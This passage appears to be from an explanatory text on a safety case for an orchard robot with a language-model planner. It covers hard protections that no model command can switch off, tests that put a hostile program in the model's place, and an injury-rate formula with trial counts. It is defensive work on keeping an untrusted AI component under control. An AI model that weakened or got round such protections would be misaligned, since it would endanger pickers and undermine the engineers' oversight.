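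| No command from the language model can switch off or weaken these protections | Inspection of the design, and tests with a hostile program in place of the model | An overlooked connection between the systems |

The hostile program would send the worst commands it could, such as to drive at full speed towards a dummy or to go to a destination on the road. It would also flood the robot with contradictory orders, or send nothing at all. Because the list of permitted commands is short, testers can cover every type. If the robot passes, the result applies to any future model that uses the same commands.

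The claim about stopping for people is the weakest link. Testing it directly would take 3 million clean hours in the orchard, but engineers can divide it into parts:

serious injuries per hour = people in the path per hour × chance of missing one × share of misses that cause serious injury

Suppose someone is in the path twice an hour, and the robot is so slow and light that only one miss in 1,000 causes a serious injury. The chance of a miss then has to be below 1 in 2,000, and showing that takes about 6,000 independent staged trials without a miss. *REDA* reports that many measurements per sensor with a child-sized dummy, but they aren't independent because they were all made with one dummy on one site.

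The assumption about injuries is the most doubtful. A slow robot may only bruise someone who is standing, but if it knocks over a ladder, the picker on it could break his neck. The domain should therefore exclude rows with ladders, and conventional software should keep the robot out of any row that the farmer has closed.

Assuming that the language model may be wrong at any time raises the first number in the formula, the rate at which the robot meets people. The figure of two people an hour may be realistic only because the planner normally avoids busy rows. A faulty plan could send the robot up and down the busiest row all day, where it might meet 20 people an hour. The chance of missing one would then have to be below 1 in 20,000, and the number of staged trials needed without a miss would rise from 6,000 to 60,000.

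The manufacturer could reduce that number by proving that the planner avoids busy rows, but it would need a new proof for every version of the model. Conventional software that keeps the robot out of closed rows has the same benefit and still works after the model is updated, although it depends on the farmer keeping the list of closed rows current. He may find that easier than judging a language model's plan, because he knows where his pickers are.

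This safety case remains valid even if the planner chooses the wrong trees every day, because photographing the wrong tree injures nobody. If the robot were fitted with a sprayer, a wrong choice could cause injury, and the manufacturer would need a further claim about treatment, supported by tests of the approved treatment map and the pump's fixed limit.
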